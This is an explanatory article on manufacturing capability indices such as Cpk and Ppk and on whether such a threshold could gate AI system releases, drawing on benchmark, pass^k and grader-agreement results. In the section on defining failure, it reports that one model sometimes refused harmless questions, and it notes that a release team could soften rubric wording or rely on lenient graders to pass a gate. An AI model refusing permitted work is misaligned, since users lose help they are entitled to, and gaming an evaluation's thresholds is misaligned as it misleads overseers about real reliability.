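# Process capability indices (Cpk) as release thresholds for AI systems

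## What is Cpk, and how do manufacturers use it to approve full production?

A process capability index measures how much a manufacturing process varies relative to the variation the customer will accept. Engineers measure some property of the finished parts, such as the diameter of a shaft, and compare the spread of the measurements with the limits on the drawing. The best-known index, Cpk, is high when nearly all parts fall well inside the limits and low when many fall close to or beyond them. The pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE traces the car industry's use of such analysis to the 1980s, and makers of electronics and aircraft now use it too.

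Manufacturers often base a release gate on Cpk. A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that a product or process must satisfy before production or deployment. The supplier makes a trial run, computes Cpk, and starts full production only if it reaches an agreed level. ISO's international standard *Statistical methods in process management* gives production acceptance as a common reason for a capability study.

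Developers of AI systems face a similar decision. They use staged testing, a sequence of increasingly realistic and larger trials, each with conditions for moving to the next, and then somebody has to decide whether to release the system to users. One idea is to base that decision on a number like Cpk, with 1.0 as the minimum. Whether that is sensible depends partly on AI, but also on what Cpk measures in a factory and whether factories accept 1.0 as a pass, which they mostly do not.

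### Variation, limits and stability

The Cpk calculation uses two numbers to describe the output of a process. The mean, μ, is the average measurement. The standard deviation, σ, measures spread and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If the measurements follow the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, μ and σ determine the share of parts at any distance from the mean. About 68% of parts lie within one standard deviation of the mean, about 95% within two, and 99.73% within three. A manufacturing textbook from the library network PALNI treats three standard deviations either side of the mean as the range of normal production.

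A specification limit is the value beyond which a measured result is unacceptable. Most dimensions have a lower limit (LSL) and an upper limit (USL), and the gap between them is the tolerance. Designers set the limits based on what the part has to do, regardless of the process used to make it, so a part must meet the same limits whether it is made on a worn-out lathe or a new one.

Every process varies a little from causes that are always at work, such as slight differences in material or temperature. A process is stable, or in statistical control, when its variation stays within predictable limits over time. Engineers use the term "special cause" for something like a bad batch of steel or a wrongly set machine, which adds a different kind of variation.

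Engineers use a control chart to tell ordinary variation from special causes. The chart plots successive samples against limits that signal when a process has probably changed. In the classic version, an inspector measures a small subgroup of consecutive parts at intervals, then plots the average of each subgroup on one chart and its range (largest minus smallest) on another. Steiner, Abraham and MacKay, in *Understanding Process Capability Indices*, count a process as stable when every point on both charts falls inside the control limits and no pattern is apparent. Control limits are based on the process's past variation and are unrelated to the specification limits, so a stable process can still produce ten per cent scrap month after month. If a process is stable and nothing major changes, next month's parts should look like this month's, and a manufacturer who approves production on the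 strength of a trial run is relying on that.

### Cp, Cpk, Pp and Ppk

A normal process takes up about six standard deviations of width, three on each side of the mean. The simplest index divides the tolerance by that width:

Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ

The mean does not appear in the formula. A process with a very narrow spread in entirely the wrong place would have an excellent Cp and produce nothing but scrap. Cpk deals with this by taking the distance from the mean to the nearer specification limit and dividing it by three standard deviations:

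Cpk = the smaller of (USL − μ) / 3σ and (μ − LSL) / 3σ

Suppose a shaft must measure 10.0 mm, give or take 0.3 mm, and the process has a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. With the mean at 10.0 mm, Cp and Cpk both equal 1.0. If the mean shifts to 10.1 mm, Cp stays at 1.0 but Cpk falls to 0.67, because the upper limit is now only 0.2 mm away. Some features, such as flatness, have only one specification limit. Jiang and Yang (2026) point out in *Practical Process Capability Indices Workflows* that Cpk is then calculated from that limit alone and Cp is not meaningful.

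The result also depends on which standard deviation engineers use. Cp and Cpk use short-term variation, the spread among parts made at nearly the same time. Pp and Ppk use the same formulas with total variation, which includes changes between batches, shifts or weeks. According to the standards body ASTM, the estimate of variability is the only difference between the two families, and the performance indices (Pp and Ppk) also include variation from special causes.

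The short-term estimate has usually come from the ranges on the control chart. The engineer averages the subgroup ranges and divides by a constant, d₂, which depends on the subgroup size. Steiner and colleagues attribute this method's popularity to its being easy to do by hand, and they calculate that with 100 measurements in 25 subgroups it is only about 86% as efficient as the ordinary sample standard deviation. For Ppk, the engineer computes the ordinary standard deviation of all the measurements pooled together. When batches differ, this figure is larger than the short-term estimate, so Ppk is lower than Cpk. American defence guidance in DAU's *Manufacturing and Quality* includes variation from changes of workers, materials, tooling and setup in a capability figure.

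### How many defects each value allows

At a Cpk of 1.0, a centred process has its specification limits three standard deviations either side of the mean. If the measurements are normally distributed, 0.27% of parts fall outside those limits, or about 2,700 per million. The table gives the same calculation for higher Cpk values and shows what happens if the mean later drifts one standard deviation towards a limit.

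| Cpk of the centred process | Distance from mean to each limit | Defects per million, centred | Defects per million after the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3σ | about 2,700 | about 22,800 |
| 4/3 (usually written 1.33) | 4σ | about 63 | about 1,350 |
| 5/3 (usually written 1.67) | 5σ | about 0.6 | about 32 |
| 2.0 | 6σ | about 0.002 | about 0.3 |

Raising Cpk from 1.0 to 4/3 cuts defects by a factor of about 43, and the next increase of the same size cuts them by a further factor of about 110. Engineers dislike running at 1.0 because it leaves no slack, and an ordinary drift multiplies the defects by eight, as the last column shows. If only one specification limit matters, the figures for the centred process halve, so a Cpk of 1.0 corresponds to between 1,350 and 2,700 defects per million, depending on where the mean sits. These figures assume a normal distribution, and a process with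 a different distribution can have the same index and a very different defect rate.

### Two worked examples

Steiner and colleagues use real data to show how much the choice of standard deviation matters. Their example is the pilot diameter of an output shaft, measured in microns from nominal, with specification limits at −25 and +25. The supplier made 300 shafts for an approval study and measured the first four in each batch of twelve, for 100 measurements in 25 subgroups. None fell outside the limits, and the histogram looked roughly normal.

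The overall mean was 0.74, so the upper limit was the nearer one. The average subgroup range was 9.76, and dividing by d₂ (2.059 for subgroups of four) gives a short-term standard deviation of 4.74. The pooled standard deviation was 6.11. From there:

Cpk = (25 − 0.74) / (3 × 4.74) = 1.71

Ppk = (25 − 0.74) / (3 × 6.11) = 1.32

Both figures come from the same measurements of the same shafts, but under a normal distribution the short-term figure implies about 0.2 defects per million and the pooled figure about 49. Comparing the squares of the two standard deviations suggests that about 40% of the total variance was between subgroups, where the range method cannot detect it. The control chart had already shown a warning sign, since the average of the fifteenth subgroup, 12.5, was above the upper control limit.

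They then altered the data, subtracting 12.5 from every measurement in the fifteenth subgroup and adding 6.25 to every measurement in the first two. This left the overall mean and all the ranges unchanged, so Cpk stayed at 1.71. The process now appeared stable on the control charts, and Ppk rose to 1.48. They conclude from this that Ppk is always the better index to report, because a customer receives all the variation in the parts, whatever its source. In a stable process the two indices are close anyway.

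Their tool-wear example is more troubling because neither index helps. As a cutting tool wears down, the dimension it cuts drifts steadily in one direction until someone replaces the tool, then jumps back. In their plot of every part over several cycles, the parts made just before each replacement fall outside the specification limits. If an inspector took five parts at the start of each cycle, when the tool is fresh, those parts would be nearly alike from one cycle to the next. The control chart would probably look stable and Ppk would be large, while the factory kept shipping defective parts made at the end of every cycle.

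Calculations on those samples can't account for the parts that nobody measured. Sampling needs to cover one or more whole cycles and, more generally, continue long enough to include every substantial source of variation. Steiner and colleagues call the combination of time frame and sampling method the "process view", and they criticize the automotive standards of their day for giving too little guidance on it. They also grant that tool wear need not be a fault, because a process that is unstable on the control chart still makes good parts if the factory changes its tools early enough.

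### Staged builds in consumer electronics

Companies that make phones, cameras and similar devices go through a sequence of trial builds before mass production, usually called the engineering validation test (EVT), the design validation test (DVT) and the production validation test (PVT). Anna-Katrina Shedletsky, chief executive of the manufacturing-software company Instrumental, gives a widely used description of this sequence in the company's *Build Better Handbook*. Before EVT, companies do small prototype runs of ten units or fewer.

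| Build | Typical quantity | What the team makes | Exit criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVT | 100 to 1,000 | The first units that both look and work like the product, in the intended materials | One production-worthy configuration that meets the requirements for function, performance and reliability |
| DVT | 300 to 2,000 | One production-worthy design, with parts from mass-production tools | High confidence in the fix for every problem that causes unacceptable yields |
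| PVT | 1,000 to 20,000 | Units for sale, provided they pass every test station | Mass-production yields at mass-production speed on at least one line, with replication to any other lines under way |

The criteria don't include Cpk or a figure for yield, the share of units that pass. Each company has to choose its own yield figure. Early failure is normal, and up to about 40% of EVT units may fail, depending on the product's complexity. At the start of PVT, the yield for cosmetic quality can be zero if the standard is high.

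The scheme works as a gate because Instrumental tells engineering leaders who miss a criterion to schedule another build and try again, even if that causes a delay. Teams may be tempted instead to start a build with EVT-grade parts and hope to finish with DVT-grade results. Shedletsky calls this XVT, with the X standing for crossed fingers, and reports from experience that it does not get a product out any sooner.

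These teams have good reason to count passes, because a finished phone either works or does not, and there is no distance to a limit to measure. The manufacturing consultant Baudin (2021) writes that the reasoning behind Cpk does not apply to go/no-go characteristics, because they have no tolerance interval, and that the relevant quantity is the probability of being free of defects, which the yield estimates.

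Engineers still use capability figures during development to study particular dimensions and processes. The Department of Energy's *Module 6B* (2021), a training course, recommends capability analysis during beta testing, so that a company has a capable process by the time it produces at scale. *DOD Manufacturing Readiness* (2010), a study by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that engineers at the aerospace company Honeywell feed capability benchmarks into a model that predicts a design's yield long before anyone builds hardware. In both cases, people weigh the index along with other factors when they make a decision.

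### The automotive approval process

Car manufacturers have the closest thing to a release gate that includes a capability number. Their suppliers follow the Production Part Approval Process (PPAP), which the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a trade body, publishes as a manual. The latest edition is the fourth, *Production Part Approval Process* (2006). PPAP is meant to establish that the supplier understands the customer's requirements and that the process has the potential to meet them consistently in an actual production run at the quoted rate.

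Prestolite Electric, which makes electrical parts for vehicles, wrote its *Supplier PPAP Handbook* (2018) to comply fully with AIAG's process. The supplier must make at least 300 consecutive parts at the normal production rate, using the production equipment, tooling and staff, and take samples from that run. For every special characteristic (a feature that affects safety, legal compliance or function), the capability index must be at least 1.67 at approval. The supplier must then keep Ppk at 1.33 or above for as long as it makes the part. Each cavity in a multi-cavity mould needs its own study.

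The higher figure at approval makes sense as a margin. A run of 300 parts misses most of the changes in material, staff and tooling that occur over months of production, so parts will probably vary less in the trial than in full production.

The capability study is only one of the 18 elements Prestolite lists for approval. It is number 11 on a list that runs from design records and an analysis of possible failures to a signed warrant. One measured dimension outside the drawing's limits leads to rejection whatever the Cpk. The supplier must also show that its gauges are good enough. For special characteristics, the measuring system should account for no more than 10% on the standard measure of gauge variation, and nobody may use a gauge at 30% or more. After approval, Prestolite may ask for a new submission if the tooling, material source, site, production method or test method changes, or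 if tooling has stood idle for twelve months.

In AIAG's 1995 edition, which Steiner and colleagues quote, the response to an index that fell short depended on the Ppk of the trial run.

| Result for a process that appears stable | Reading in the 1995 edition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Ppk above 1.67 | Probably meets the customer's requirements | After approval, begin production under the approved control plan |
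| Ppk from 1.33 to 1.67 | May not meet them | After approval, begin production, with extra attention to the characteristic until an ongoing Cpk of 1.33 |
| Ppk below 1.33 | Substandard | Improve the process as a high priority under a corrective action plan, normally with more inspection or testing until an ongoing Cpk of 1.33; the customer must approve the interim control plan |

Processes that seemed unstable needed special attention until they were stable and had a Cpk of at least 1.33. The output shaft from the worked example has a Ppk of 1.32, which puts it in the bottom row by 0.01, while its Cpk of 1.71 would have put it in the top row.

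In these rows, a poor index led to more inspection and an improvement plan, with the customer's consent, rather than a flat refusal. Inspection can substitute for capability because inspectors can catch bad parts before they leave the factory. A supply agreement between the component maker MKS and the chip-equipment company Applied Materials, reproduced in Law Insider's *MKS' Process Quality*, similarly requires a formal corrective action plan for any process without a Cpk of 1.33. Prestolite is stricter and grants no interim approval, so it either approves or rejects a submission.

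AIAG and its German counterpart, the carmakers' association VDA, overhauled the statistics used for production approval in their first joint manual on statistical process control, published on 1 July 2026. AIAG's *International Cooperation for Higher Quality* (2026) presents the manual as a common method for approving, monitoring and controlling production processes. In *A First Look at the AIAGVDA SPC Manual*, a review of the draft, Vandenbemden (2026) noted that studies of machine performance and process performance both use Pp and Ppk, separately from the capability indices. *From Theory to Shop Floor*, by the training firm Plexus International, describes three situations: the short-term performance of a machine, the preliminary performance of a process in early production that is not yet stable, and the long-term capability of a stable process. According to *Release of AIAG VDA SPC Manual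 1st Edition*, by the certification company DQS, a supplier whose control chart reveals special causes may not issue a Cpk report and must use Pp and Ppk instead.

A process is new at the time of approval, and one trial run is weak evidence that it is stable. A supplier can properly report Ppk at that point, but not Cpk, which requires a longer period of charting. Taken strictly, a rule that bars release below a certain Cpk requires people to report a number before they can justify it, though much of industry does so anyway.

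DQS also reports that the manual contains fixed minimum thresholds that all the global carmakers have agreed on. This seems inconsistent with VDA (2026), which describes the manual as non-mandatory guidance. DQS itself says that a certified supplier adopts the manual when its customers' requirements call for it, so for now the customer still seems to decide which threshold applies.

### Where 1.0 serves as a floor

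Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, list 1.00, 1.33 and 1.67 as thresholds that manufacturers routinely adopt for supplier qualification, pilot production and release, and describe 1.33 as the commonly used criterion. In their review of workflows, they grade a process by its Cp as not capable below 1.00, marginally capable from 1.00 to 1.33, and capable from 1.33 upwards.

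Other sources give higher minimums. The textbook *Process capability* gives about 1.3 as the usual minimum and 1.67 or more for uses that affect health and safety. *Process Capability Overview*, part of the documentation for JMP's statistical software, cites a standard text by Montgomery for a minimum of 1.33. Parendo (2025), a quality specialist at Collins Aerospace, reports that industry standards and customers commonly require 1.33 or 1.67.

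The closest thing to a published minimum of 1.0 before full production comes from defence procurement. The US military grades suppliers on a ten-step scale of manufacturing readiness levels, and level 9 is the last step before full-rate production. An older wording, reproduced by the British engineering organisation TWI, defined level 9 as control of the processes to "three-sigma or some other appropriate quality level" in a low-rate production environment. If the process is centred and three standard deviations on each side of the mean just fit within the tolerance, Cp is 1.0. But that wording also allowed other quality levels, and the Department of Defense's *Manufacturing Readiness Level Definitions* doesn't include the three-sigma figure. It requires only process capability at "an appropriate quality level" for level 9.

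American auditors have cared more about whether a process is stable than about any particular Cpk value. GAO found that the leading commercial firms it visited required manufacturing processes to be in control before low-rate production began, whereas the defence criteria proposed at the time allowed this to come later. GAO (2010) recommended that the Department of Defense look at strengthening those criteria, and later closed the recommendation as implemented. In one assessment of weapon programmes, however, GAO found that fewer than half of the 15 programmes it checked for this had shown that their critical manufacturing processes were in statistical control.

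One reason a Cpk of 1.0 is rarely enough is that complex products have many characteristics, and the chances of failure add up. Baudin gives the example of an automatic transmission case with more than 2,000 critical dimensions. Each dimension can have its own Cpk, but no formula combines them into one Cpk for the case. As an illustration, if we assume that 2,000 dimensions vary independently and that each comes from a centred normal process, a Cpk of 1.0 for each dimension would leave fewer than one case in 200 with every dimension within its limits. The share would be about 88% at a Cpk of 4/3 and about 99.9% at 5/3.

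A minimum Cpk of 1.0 for AI systems would require only borderline capability, and most car manufacturers would still ask a supplier at that level for a corrective action plan. It might be defensible for a single characteristic whose failure has mild consequences, or where someone inspects every unit afterwards.

### Criticism of the index

Statisticians were objecting to Cpk within a few years of the car industry adopting it. "The Use and Abuse of Cpk", a four-part series by B. H. Gunter, appeared in *Quality Progress* in 1989. "Process Capability Indices: Just Say No!", a conference paper by Joseph Pignatiello and John Ramberg, followed four years later. Steiner and colleagues consider Gunter's series one of the good reviews of the subject, but still found "much confusion and misunderstanding" about what the indices mean. They partly blame QS-9000, the automotive standard of the time. Its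 manuals set requirements in Cpk in one place and in Ppk in another. They also had a separate rule for processes that were "chronically unstable" but predictable, without clearly explaining what such a process was.

Cpk reduces a process's location, spread, shape and behaviour over time to a single ratio, so quite different processes can have the same value. For example, two processes with equal means and standard deviations have the same Cpk even if one is skewed and produces far more defects. Estimating Cpk from a small sample adds further error.

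Steiner and colleagues would keep the capability index but never report it alone. They want a supplier to send a control chart to show stability, a histogram to show the shape of the distribution, and Ppk to compare the output with the specification limits, all based on at least 100 measurements spread over the reporting period. With that evidence, they accept a simple default of Ppk above 1.33. Parendo defends the indices as a way to find problems early, while they are still cheap to correct, and to judge whether a process will stay capable in full production. Parendo also admits that people do not always check stability and normality, especially where software computes the indices automatically and in bulk, and suggests closer checks on processes where results look odd or the risk is high.

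These replies concede a good deal, because they defend an index used by someone who also looks at the charts, and a pass mark on a form gives much less information. Specialists also disagree about which index to use. Steiner and colleagues prefer Ppk in every situation. Parendo reports that many practitioners favour Cpk for qualifying a process, because it reflects what the process could do if it stayed in control. That helps an engineer decide what to fix. The case for Ppk looks stronger for a buyer, who will receive whatever the process actually produces. But according to JMP, interpreting Ppk requires both the centre and the spread of the process to be stable.

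*Achieving Acceptable Cp and Cpk Values in Sheetmetal Stampings* (Hackett and Pawlitz, 1999) describes the approval of body parts for the 2000 Neon, a small car from DaimlerChrysler. Stamped parts had to reach a Cpk above 1.33, and the requirement could rise to 1.67 at final sign-off. Hackett and Pawlitz credit the PPAP requirements with making approvals consistent. However, the Cpk requirement made some critical parts hard to approve and occasionally drew resources to the wrong place.

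They also warn that such a requirement can change how a company applies a tolerance. Cpk is a ratio, so a team under pressure can raise it by making better parts or by persuading someone to widen the specification limits.

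## What would a capability index measure in an AI system?

To calculate a Cpk, an engineer needs units, a characteristic to measure, a limit for it, a gauge, and a way to group the units by batch or period. An AI system has a rough counterpart for each. The table compares them with those for the output shaft from the worked example.

| Input to the index | Output shaft | AI system |
|---|---|---|
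| Unit produced | One shaft | One answer, or one completed task |
| Measured characteristic | Pilot diameter | Response time, size of an error, or whether the answer is acceptable |
| Specification limit | 25 microns either side of nominal | A maximum delay or error, or a written rule for what is acceptable |
| Measuring instrument | A gauge | An answer key, a person or another AI model |
| Batch | Twelve shafts | Repeated answers to one input, or all answers from one day or one version |

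### Identical copies, varying answers

The trained model is a poor unit for a capability index, even though it is what a company releases. Unlike 300 shafts, which all differ slightly, 300 copies of a model are identical files of numbers, so an engineer would learn no more from testing all of them than from testing one.

In an AI system, the quantity that varies is the output. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes an AI system as a random mapping. For each query, the system draws an answer from a probability distribution, and a rule for the task marks the answer as acceptable or not. If the right answer to a sum is 42, the rule accepts "42.0" and "forty-two" and rejects "43". The failure rate is the chance of an unacceptable answer, averaged over the queries people send, so it changes if the mix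 of queries changes.

Most of the variation comes from the inputs, because some questions are harder than others. Some comes from random sampling. A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so the same question can get different answers. Variation also comes from the tools and documents the system can use, and from how busy the servers are. Load matters because servers process requests in groups, and the arithmetic comes out slightly differently for groups of different sizes. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, ran a model on their own machine with software meant to prevent these differences. The software helped while the server was quiet, but disagreement between identical requests rose 8.4-fold under load.

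A badly cut shaft goes to one customer, but a fault in a model is in every copy and affects everyone who sends the kind of input that triggers it. An average failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every user gets one bad answer in a thousand, or that one user in a thousand gets only bad answers.

Different models can share a fault. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sets of four closely related easy questions. In one spatial reasoning set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of the question, and 78 of 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three versions together produced 11 failures.

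This makes choosing a batch awkward. Variation among repeated answers to one input most closely matches the short-term variation in Cpk. Total variation, as in Ppk, would also include differences across inputs, days and versions. An engineer who repeats a few questions many times would miss much of that wider variation, like an inspector who measures parts only when the cutting tool is fresh.

### Measurements and pass/fail outcomes

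Cpk applies directly to characteristics that are ordinary measurements. Suppose a system must respond within 2 seconds, and its response times average 1.1 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. Because there is only an upper limit, the one-sided formula that Jiang and Yang give applies. Cpk is (2 − 1.1) / (3 × 0.3) = 1.0. A model that estimates delivery times can be wrong in either direction, so it would have two limits, like the shaft.

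The shape of the distribution can still be a problem. Response times cannot fall below zero, and a few are usually very long. FIU's *Process Capability and Process Performance Metrics* (2012), a set of lecture slides, includes a similar example, a chemical residue that has an upper limit and cannot fall below zero. The example uses a transformation to make the data look more normally distributed. The slides also describe a simpler method, which uses the distance between the 0.135th and 99.865th percentiles as the spread.

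Much of what people want to know about an AI system is pass/fail, such as whether the code ran or the diagnosis was right. Applying the Cpk formula directly to such results gives meaningless values. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 99% of answers pass, the mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation is about 0.1. The formula then gives 1.64 with a lower limit of 0.5 and 0.30 with a lower limit of 0.9, although both limits separate passes from failures in the same way. The FIU slides follow AIAG's 1995 guidance, which defines capability for pass/fail data as the average proportion that fails.

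That proportion can still go on the Cpk scale if we ask which normal process would fail equally often. Take a normal process with only an upper limit, and let Z be the number of standard deviations from the mean to the limit. Then Cpk = Z / 3. The failure rate p is the share of the curve beyond the limit:

p = 1 − Φ(Z) = 1 − Φ(3 × Cpk)

Here Φ(Z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point Z standard deviations above the mean. Solving for the index gives the equivalent Cpk:

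Equivalent Cpk = Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / 3

The inverse function Φ⁻¹, the normal quantile, converts a share of the area under the normal curve back into a number of standard deviations. The last column of the table applies each failure rate to a system that answers a billion requests a day.

| Failure rate | Normal quantile of 1 − p | Equivalent Cpk | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.43 | 100 million |
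| 1% | 2.33 | 0.78 | 10 million |
| 0.135% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.35 million |
| 0.0032% | 4.00 | 1.33 | about 32,000 |
| 0.00003% | 5.00 | 1.67 | about 290 |

At an equivalent Cpk of 1.0, this system would fail about 16 times a second. That rate might be acceptable if the failures are clumsy sentences, but not if they are dangerous medical advice.

Converting a failure rate to an equivalent Cpk adds no information. Requiring an equivalent Cpk of 1.0 means allowing a failure rate of 0.135%, and the failure rate is easier to understand. Pass/fail data also don't record near misses. The shaft measurements could be used to estimate a defect rate even though every shaft was within the limits, but a hundred acceptable chatbot answers don't show how close any of them came to failing. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) adapts Cpk differently, with an index called SCFC that divides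 by the width of a confidence interval instead of the spread of outputs.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of unit. Suppose an AI agent needs 100 steps to finish a task, each step fails independently 0.135% of the time, and any failure ruins the task. The equivalent Cpk is 1.0 per step, but 12.6% of tasks fail, so the equivalent Cpk per task is only 0.38.

### One try or every try

Developers usually report accuracy on a single try (pass@1). A business that runs the same task thousands of times may care more about whether the system gets it right every time. Pass^k is the probability that all k trials of a task succeed, and some teams use it in their release gates. If each trial succeeds independently with probability q, pass^k equals q^k, so a task that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^4 of about 66%.

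*Humanity's First Exam* measures both. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and each family tests the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times per model and estimated pass^4 as the share of possible groups of four runs in which every answer was right. A model that got five of the six runs right had a pass@1 of 83% on that question but a pass^4 of only 33%.

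Their strictest measure, family pass^4, requires success on all 16 attempts, four at each of the family's four questions. The table gives some of their results, with the equivalent Cpk values in brackets.

| Model | Single try | All four tries at one question | All 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% (0.67) | 97.5% (0.65) | 92.4% (0.48) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% (0.57) | 93.8% (0.51) | 80.5% (0.29) |
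| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% (0.50) | 91.5% (0.46) | 73.7% (0.21) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% (0.45) | 87.8% (0.39) | 63.0% (0.11) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% (0.16) | 52.6% (0.02) | 18.6% (−0.30) |

The index is negative when more than half of the units fail. Every index in the table comes from the same set of answers, so a developer could report 0.45 or 0.11 for Claude Opus 5.5 without changing the model. The order of models can also change. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.1% on single tries, slightly ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, and 79.1% across families, slightly behind it, though both gaps are within the margin of error.

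If GPT-6.2 Astra had failed every question at random 2.2% of the time, it would have got four in a row right only 91.5% of the time. It actually did so 97.5% of the time, so it mostly failed the same few questions repeatedly. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest from questions that it got right only some of the time. Running more repeats would help a developer find more questions that a model sometimes fails, but finding more that it always fails would require new questions.

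A model's score also depends on its settings. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its family pass^4 fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. Release approval would therefore have to cover a model together with its settings, much as PPAP approval covers a part together with the process that makes it.

None of these models reaches 1.0 on any of the measures, but this is little evidence about everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of slightly older models had got wrong. People did not reach 1.0 either. Without calculators or web searches, they got 80.3% of their answers right on the full set of candidate questions, equivalent to a Cpk of 0.28. Kelly and colleagues then dropped every question that fewer than three of four people had solved, along with others that failed a quality check. On the remaining questions, people's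 accuracy was 90.8%, equivalent to a Cpk of 0.44.

### Checking the gauge

Before a factory relies on a capability study, it checks its gauges. Several people measure the same parts several times, and an engineer works out how much of the variation comes from the parts and how much from the measuring. Prestolite's cut-offs of 10% and 30% match the AIAG guidelines in Minitab's *Is my measurement system acceptable?*, which also require a gauge to be able to sort the output into at least five distinct categories.

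Pass/fail inspection needs a different check. Two inspectors who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck, and Quality Magazine warns that excellent raw agreement can hide an unreliable system. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In an example from JMP (2022), two inspectors agree on 86% of parts when chance alone would give about 50%, so kappa is 0.72. Under JMP's guideline, a kappa above 0.75 is excellent and one below 0.40 is marginal or poor.

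AI systems are easiest to grade when there is an answer key. Kelly and colleagues had one model compare each answer with the key and another model audit the answers marked wrong. The audit flagged only 3% of those as possibly right, which is about 0.3% of all the answers. But a Cpk of 1.0 allows a failure rate of only 0.135%, so even with this fairly clean grading, the doubtful cases alone would be about twice the allowed failure rate.

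Without an answer key, developers rely on people or other models to grade outputs. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model graders on about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where experts chose between pairs of chatbot answers, a grader that matched the experts 85% of the time had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.48, and the best grader reached 0.51. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the best kappa was 0.88.

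Consistent graders were not necessarily accurate. Two of the graders gave almost the same verdicts each time they repeated the test, but those verdicts depended heavily on which answer came first. A gauge that always reads ten microns too high is also consistent but inaccurate, though a machinist can detect the error by measuring a reference block of known size.

Human graders disagree too. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI, agreement (kappa) was 0.76 between pairs of people and 0.71 between people and the model grader. On that rubric, at least, replacing a person with a model would lower agreement only slightly.

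Grader leniency is more dangerous for a release gate than random disagreement, because it always raises the index. Mouzouni found that a model grader, asked once about each answer, approved between 38% and 94% of wrong answers. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time, which is equivalent to a Cpk of 0.78, and the grader never rejects a good answer. The measured index would be 0.83 if the grader missed 38% of failures and 1.08 if it missed 94%, enough to pass a gate set at 1.0.

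Adding more graders may not fix this. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) point out that models with similar training can agree for the same wrong reason. In their tests, the majority vote of 17 models was wrong on 23% of items from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They adapted the factory's gauge study, treating the items, the graders and changes such as swapping the order of the answers as separate sources of variation. This let them rank verdicts by risk without knowing the right answers. The error rate was about 6% in the half they ranked safest, which suggests that people should check the other half.

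A model grader may not even give the same reading twice. Zhu and Zhang sent identical ranking requests a day apart and got 78% agreement, below the 99% they required. Their task was close to a worst case because the candidates were almost impossible to tell apart, but a factory still would not approve parts with a gauge this inconsistent.

### Where the limit comes from

A shaft has to fit into another part, and a designer can calculate the diameters at which it would jam or rattle. The limit for response time is slightly less exact, but a company can find out how long its users will wait. Honesty and harm have no unit of measurement and no comparable calculation, so someone has to write a rule, which people will interpret differently.

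How closely model graders agree with humans depends on the criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used seven criteria to assess replies to users showing signs of psychosis, such as whether a reply validates a delusion. Agreement (kappa) between a human consensus and individual model graders ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, depending on the criterion and the grader.

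Some of this disagreement is about where the limit should be. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three automated safety graders agreed only moderately to substantially (kappas from 0.47 to 0.66). One of them, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others, but more about chemical weapons. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model graders were more permissive than the stricter of two clinicians. In a factory, the drawing sets the limit and the gauge measures the part. When the characteristic is harm, the grader both sets the limit and measures the response, so it is hard to tell a measurement error from a different limit.

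Context also matters, since the same facts about drug doses may be acceptable in a reply to a nurse and harmful in a reply to someone in crisis. Honesty is difficult to measure for a different reason. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong, compared with 7% for OpenAI's. The scoring treats hesitant and confident wrong answers alike, which is reasonable for measuring accuracy but probably not for measuring honesty.

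Even on easy questions, the definition of failure changes the index. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes refused harmless questions, and Kelly and colleagues counted these refusals as failures. If they had counted refusals and answers cut off by the length limit as correct, the model's family pass^4 would have risen from 63.0% to 67.4%, and its equivalent Cpk from 0.11 to 0.15. Hackett and Pawlitz warned that a team under pressure might get its tolerances widened. With a written rule, the team can do the same by softening a few words, and nobody can check the new wording the way they can check a machined part, by fitting it to its mating part.

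When a process has no specification, the FIU slides recommend describing its output without a capability index. Their example is attendance at a professional society's monthly meetings, predicted to be between 34 and 57 people 80% of the time. A developer with no defensible limit for harm could similarly publish the spread of severity ratings and let readers judge whether it is acceptable.

### Many characteristics, one number

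Even with good limits, each index covers only one characteristic. Baudin (2023), in *Process Capability Indices*, describes a colleague who wanted a single figure for a chain of processes that involved measuring thicknesses and leak currents and checking visually for scratches. A multivariate version of Cpk exists, but Baudin notes that it is not commonly used.

An average index can hide large differences between types of question. Gemini 4 Carbon's equivalent Cpk was 0.29 across all question families, but 0.65 for mathematical and algorithmic questions and 0.17 for vision. The overall figure would be of little use to a company that wants the model to check arithmetic on invoices or count stock in photographs.

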